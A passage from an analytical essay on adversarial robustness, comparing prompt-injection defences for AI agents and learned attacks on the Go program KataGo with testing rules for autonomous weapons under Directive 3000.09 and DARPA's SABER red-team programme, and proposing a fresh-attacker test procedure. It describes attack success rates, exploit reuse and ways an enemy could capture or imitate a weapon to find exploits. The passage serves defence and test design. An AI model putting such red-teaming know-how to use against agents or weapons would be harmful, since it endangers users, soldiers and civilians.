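In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of five models. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request, reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, and ROPE each reduced it by at most 7 points. But on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents under Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks, compared with 47% and 37% for the same two agents without a defence.

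ROPE kept the loss small on both benchmarks, so a large loss is not inevitable. However, several of the same researchers developed ROPE, so a test by another group would be more convincing. CaMeL was not tested on the second benchmark because it needs extensive rules for each set of tools. Filters can cause losses too, since PIGuard and a similar filter cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on the first benchmark.

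Users can reduce the conflict by delegating less. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the request spelled out the whole action and in 54% when it left the action to outside content, although the second figure comes from only 24 cases. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to give narrow instructions, stay logged out of websites where possible, and check each request for confirmation. Users who take these precautions lose some of the convenience that makes an agent worth having.

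### How quickly the defender must update

A continuous cycle also depends on T being short. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against a different one. A working exploit can therefore often be reused until the developer changes the model, and everyone who runs that model is exposed to it.

OpenAI can send a new version of Atlas to every user. KataGo's developer can publish a repaired network but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. Even users who update have to wait for the repair. The network that Tseng and colleagues found resistant to the December attacker came about three months after KataGo began training on that attacker's positions. The next attacker took 293 GPU-days of further training, which a hundred GPUs could finish in about three days.

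The developer also has to find out that an attack exists. OpenAI monitors its services for signs of attack, but nobody can monitor a downloaded Go program playing in private. If the developer never learns of an exploit, or cannot update the copies in use, T has no limit, and an attacker can eventually recover the cost of even a very expensive attack.

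## What this means for autonomous weapons before they are fielded

A military has good reason to look for exploits in an autonomous weapon before fielding it, because soldiers in the middle of a war may wait months for a repaired version, whereas a Go player can download a repaired network in minutes. American rules already require tests against an enemy who adapts, but they don't specify how capable that enemy should be.

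### The American rule on testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

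Under the directive, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense's 2012 version also mentioned adaptive adversaries but required testing to "ensure" this result. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can ensure that an attacker will find nothing. But the directive gives no measure of sufficient confidence, such as a number of opponents, a computing budget or an acceptable failure rate, and it does not mention learned attackers.

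Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment, such as incoming missiles, do not need the senior review but must still be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

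A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, or the countermeasures expected from the enemy, have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. After smaller changes, testers must confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded" and examine any new operating state. Retraining a network on a newly found exploit would probably count as a smaller change, so testers would not have to search for new exploits against the retrained network.

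The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Just Security, a law and policy site, still described the update as pending in July, and no new text appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

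The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", including unintended ones. A weapon could meet that definition by coping with rain, dust and unfamiliar ground, even if it failed against an adversary searching for its weak points, so it matters whether the updated directive keeps the phrase about adaptive adversaries.

According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". The American directive has a similar clause on human judgment. Both are standards for supervision, so a weapon can meet them and still have an exploit.

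Outsiders cannot tell how well the American rule works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review. An adversarially trained weapon may have been tested against a newly trained attacker without the public knowing.

### DARPA's air combat and SABER programmes

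DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human pilot 5–0. DARPA later put similar programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, which flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

These events tested whether a learned pilot could fight well, first in simulation and then in the air. Neither seems to have pitted a finished agent against an attacker trained to beat it. The human pilot in 2020 was a new opponent, but had only five fights to find a weakness. KataGo also looked unbeatable to humans until researchers trained an attacker against it.

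DARPA's SABER programme comes closer to such a test. It is setting up a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER*, is that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tried attacks on AI in simulation or under tightly controlled physical conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings.

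Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out the plan. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, describes two exercises of nine months, with four experiments in each:

- **Ground vehicle:** An autonomous vehicle drives across terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed.
- **Drone:** A small rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions by itself after jamming has cut off its operator, and the red team tries to make the missions fail.

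The red team can combine physical objects, manipulated inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Hidden-box access apparently means no direct access to the system. DARPA sets no limit on the red team's computing power but measures how much it uses.

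The programme scores the red team with one number:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), T is 0.6 and C is 0.4, then R is 2. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time, R rises to 2.5, a 25% improvement, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The programme's goal for the last experiment is a 40% improvement. Someone deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to see the damage and the cost separately, though a single score may suit a programme manager.

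SABER is only a partial test of hardening. Its red team attacks systems that other teams have built, as an outside enemy would. The drone's developers are hardening it against jamming, but nothing in the plan suggests that either system has trained against a learned attacker. DARPA says making the targets more robust is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it finds. SABER could therefore show how easily a battlefield system fails, but not whether adversarial training would have helped. DARPA planned to start in November 2025, and no results appear to be public.

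### How the Go results could carry over to weapons

The rules of Go list every move an attacker can make, but a weapon's developer has to guess what an enemy might do. The enemy's jammers and decoys are usually secret, some do not exist yet, and enemy soldiers will improvise. If the simulated attacker can manoeuvre and jam but cannot throw a tarpaulin over a tank, the weapon gets no practice against tanks hidden that way. Such limits on the attacker can matter a lot. In the poker experiments, an attacker that removed the victim's moves did far more damage than one that replaced them.

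Attackers can also combine methods. DARPA quotes Bastian as saying that AI has known weaknesses, but that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield".

The developer has to guess the enemy's goal as well. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, in a letter about the 90-day rewrite, warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an accident that harmed allies or civilians. An enemy might therefore manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an accident. A training attacker rewarded only for surviving, or for shooting the weapon down, gets no reward for finding this kind of attack.

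The enemy's task becomes easier once the weapon is in use, because the enemy can capture and study it. In 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone. An enemy who recovers an autonomous weapon might extract its network. Even without access to the weights, the enemy might run the hardware in a laboratory, feed it images and record what it does. The enemy can then train a new attacker against the fixed network for as long as the computing budget lasts.

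An enemy without a captured weapon could film it in action, train an imitation, and search the imitation for attacks. The evidence is mixed on whether those attacks would work on the real weapon. Some attacks in Go also beat programs that the attackers had never trained against, but injections that fooled one language-model agent seldom worked on a different model. Much would depend on how closely the imitation reproduced the weapon's mistakes.

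Many identical weapons can share one exploit. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), part of the command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Building at scale probably means many drones will run the same software.

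Suppose a commander sends out 100 drones, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. On average one fails, and the chance of ten or more failures is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that the drones fail only if the enemy has an exploit that works on all of them, and the chance of that is 1%. The average is still one failure, but in one attack out of a hundred, all 100 drones fail together. A test report that gives only the average failure rate would look the same in both cases. A shared exploit is also worth more to the enemy, who can justify spending more to find it.

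Extra search protected KataGo against some attackers, but a small drone also has less room for it. DARPA told bidders for SABER to assume that a drone runs a small model on its own graphics processor, and a drone in a fight has little time to compute. The attackers that worked best against KataGo with a modest amount of search may therefore be more relevant to weapons.

Repair is also likely to be slower than in Go. The developer may not learn about an exploit for some time, because a drone that fails to return leaves few records. Engineers then have to reproduce the failure, retrain the network, retest the weapon and get the new version to units in the field. Skipping the tests would be risky because retraining made several of the simulated robots worse at their ordinary tasks. But while testing continues, the enemy can keep using the exploit against every copy.

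The directive's requirement for fast reprogramming addresses part of this problem, but it does not specify how fast. A weapon that engineers can reprogram in a day may still spend months in testing.

### Where the comparison is weak

Adversarial training had its best results in experiments where the attacker could do only a few things, within fixed limits. If physics limits a real enemy in the same way, hardened weapons may withstand new attackers better than the Go programs did. A Go attacker can build almost any shape on the board, whereas an aircraft cannot turn more tightly than its wings allow and a tank cannot jump over a hill.

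Attacks on a real weapon may also be fragile. Go stones stay exactly where a player puts them, whereas wind, dust and poor light disturb any arrangement of objects on a battlefield. An exploit that depends on exact positions could work every time in simulation and fail outdoors. DARPA similarly contrasts a battlefield with the "relatively pristine control" of most published tests.

But physics limits movement more than appearance. An enemy can paint patterns on vehicles, light fires, tow dummy tanks and transmit false signals, in practically endless combinations. The objection is therefore stronger for a network that flies an aircraft than for one that identifies objects in camera images.

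Real combat also allows few trials. Learned attackers play huge numbers of games before they win reliably, and no army can lose that many vehicles. The enemy has to train its attacker in a simulator, which may misrepresent the weapon. This is a serious obstacle for an enemy who has only watched the weapon from a distance, but much less of one for an enemy who has a working copy and needs live trials only to confirm exploits found in simulation. After that, an exploit may be easy to use, as Kellin Pelrine's wins against KataGo without computer help suggest.

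A military can try to keep working copies of its weapons out of enemy hands. Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms, and a weapon that explodes on its target leaves little to study. But this becomes harder as a military fields more weapons. If it fields 10,000 drones and 99.9% are destroyed, erased or recovered by their owners, ten are still left for the enemy.

Human supervision is perhaps the best argument against comparing autonomous weapons to the Go programs. The programs played without help and made mistakes that an amateur would have caught. An operator who saw a drone circling a decoy could call it off. The American directive requires controls that let trained operators deactivate a weapon's functions.

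Supervision works only if the operator notices the problem in time and still has a link to the weapon. SABER's drone exercise assumes that jamming has cut off human control, because that is when the drone needs its autonomy. The operator may also depend on the weapon's own assessment of the situation. A display of the Go program's estimates would have shown it comfortably ahead while the attacker closed in on the ring. DARPA seems aware of this, since it counts the human supervisor's bad decisions toward the red team's success.

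Commanders can also order an end to supervision. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon with more autonomy, but in a hard-fought war they may well get it. Testers should therefore examine the most autonomous mode a weapon is capable of, even if nobody plans to use it.

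A commander who sends drones along with artillery and crewed aircraft does not depend on one neural network, and a force with several different networks is less likely to fail all at once. Cheap drones can also fail often and still be worth sending. The memo that Vincent obtained refers to "winning the cost exchange", which drones can do even if the enemy defeats half of them.

This argument applies to failed missions but not to unintended engagements, the directive's term for force used against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. If a drone misses its target, the loss is the price of the drone, but if an enemy steers it into a hospital, no number of successful missions makes up for the harm. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the weapon's objectives, so a weapon that never fires would not meet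 the standard.

The factors behind these objections make an enemy less likely to find an exploit and reduce the harm from some of the exploits it does find. They help least with a mass-produced drone that identifies targets by camera and keeps working when jammed.

### What 300 engagements can show

Suppose a weapon goes through 300 test engagements without a failure. If its true chance of failing is p, the probability of such a clean record is

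(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

The calculation assumes that the engagements are independent. If the weapon and its opponent always respond in the same way, 300 runs from the same starting position provide no more information than one. The calculation also assumes that the enemy will behave like the opponents in the test, and this assumption failed in Go. The final victim of the nine rounds lost a few per cent of its games to attackers it had trained against, but it lost 81% to the fresh atari attacker at 512 visits. At a 3% failure rate, 300 games against a known attacker would contain about 9 losses, while 300 against the fresh one would contain about 243. Playing 3,000 games against the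 known attacker would have measured the 3% rate more precisely without showing how often the victim would lose to the fresh one.

Using several attackers is better, but it changes what the test can show. If ten attackers play 30 engagements each and the weapon never fails, the bound of 1% applies to the average over all ten. An enemy would use the best attacker, not an average one. For the most dangerous of the ten, the testers can rule out only failure rates above

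1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The number of attackers sets another limit. If a team trains attackers independently with one method and none beats the weapon, the same formula, with attackers in place of engagements, gives the largest share of attackers trained this way that might still succeed.

| Attackers trained, all unsuccessful | Share that might still succeed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
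| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true share of attackers that work were 26%, an enemy who trained ten with the same method would have a 95% chance of producing at least one that worked. A tester with a fixed budget therefore often learns more from training another attacker than from running more engagements against the old ones. This calculation does not cover an enemy with a better training method.

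### A test with fresh attackers

The evidence from Go and simulated robots supports a more demanding test before fielding, and the procedure below is inferred from it. SABER already includes several parts of this procedure, such as a separate red team, different levels of access and a record of computing power, but neither SABER nor Directive 3000.09 prescribes the whole procedure.

1. The developer freezes the release candidate, including its onboard computer, its settings and the instructions for its operators.
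2. A separate team that took no part in the hardening states its budgets in advance, in computing time, simulated engagements and live trials.
3. The team trains attackers at each level of access, from watching the weapon to reading its weights.
4. It uses several starting points, such as the developer's known attackers, half-trained networks that have not learned the known attacks, and tactics designed by soldiers.
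5. At fixed points in the budget, it freezes the attackers and measures how often the weapon fails in new engagements.
6. It tries the most damaging attacks on real hardware outdoors.
7. It reports the worst failure rate at each budget, with failed missions and unintended engagements listed separately.

The different starting points guard against an attacker that keeps refining one mediocre strategy, as several did in the later rounds of Go. They also give the team a better chance of finding an unrelated weakness, as happened with the gift attack.

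Step 5 calls for new engagements because picking the worst result out of many exaggerates the failure rate. Suppose each of 100 attackers beats the weapon 1% of the time, and the team tries each one in 30 engagements. At least one attacker will very probably win twice or more, which looks like a failure rate of about 7%. Running a second set of engagements with only the attacker that won most often corrects this.

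The levels of access correspond to different wartime situations. On the first day of a war, an enemy may only have watched the weapon at exhibitions and in exercises. After a few months, the enemy may have captured a copy. A weapon that fails against an attacker who has only watched it probably should not be fielded, but one that fails only when the attacker can read its weights could still be worth fielding if it reliably erases them.

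Reporting how the failure rate changes with the attacker's computing budget, rather than a single pass or fail, lets commanders compare the result with the computing power a particular enemy could use. For example, testers might report that, with gray-box access, no attacker made more than 5% of missions fail after 1,000 GPU-days, but that the rate was still rising. An armed group might never reach 1,000 GPU-days, while a large state could exceed that many times over.

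A curve that has stopped rising is only weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can stall for a long time before it succeeds, as the original cyclic attacker did. The report should therefore also give the number of attackers and describe how each one's training went, so readers can judge whether the search was thorough.

Simulation also limits the test, because attackers trained in a simulator can find only exploits that exist there. Live trials in step 6 can rule out exploits that do not work outdoors, but they cannot reveal those the simulator left out. Some of the live budget should go to people who know the weapon and are free to try anything, including using tarpaulins. In the language-model contests, human attackers found injections that automated search had missed.

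The military would also need somewhere to run such tests. Bastian's presentation lists the lack of a testing ground for AI red teams as a gap, along with a lack of tools and of rules for certifying the teams. It contrasts this with the military's established cybersecurity process, in which testers first look for vulnerabilities with the developer and later attack the system as an enemy would. NSPM-11 orders a plan that should include an AI test range, if funding is available. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already oversees standards for realistic testing and is among the intended users of SABER's results, so that office seems well suited to take on the work.

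Learned attackers that succeed against the weapon in testing would need protection from theft. A stolen attacker would spare the enemy the most expensive part of developing an attack, and it would remain useful until every copy of the weapon had been repaired.

If the weapon fails, the developer will want to retrain it against the attackers that beat it. Those attackers are then known, so the team has to train new ones for the next test. The budget and schedule therefore need to allow for at least two rounds from the start. Otherwise a team under pressure to deliver will be tempted to rerun the old attackers and report a pass.

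The same exercise can measure how quickly the developer responds. The team hands over one working exploit and records the time until a repaired version has passed its tests and reached a unit in the field. The directive requires rapid reprogramming in general terms, and this exercise would measure it in days. During those days, an enemy with the same exploit could keep using it against every weapon of that type.
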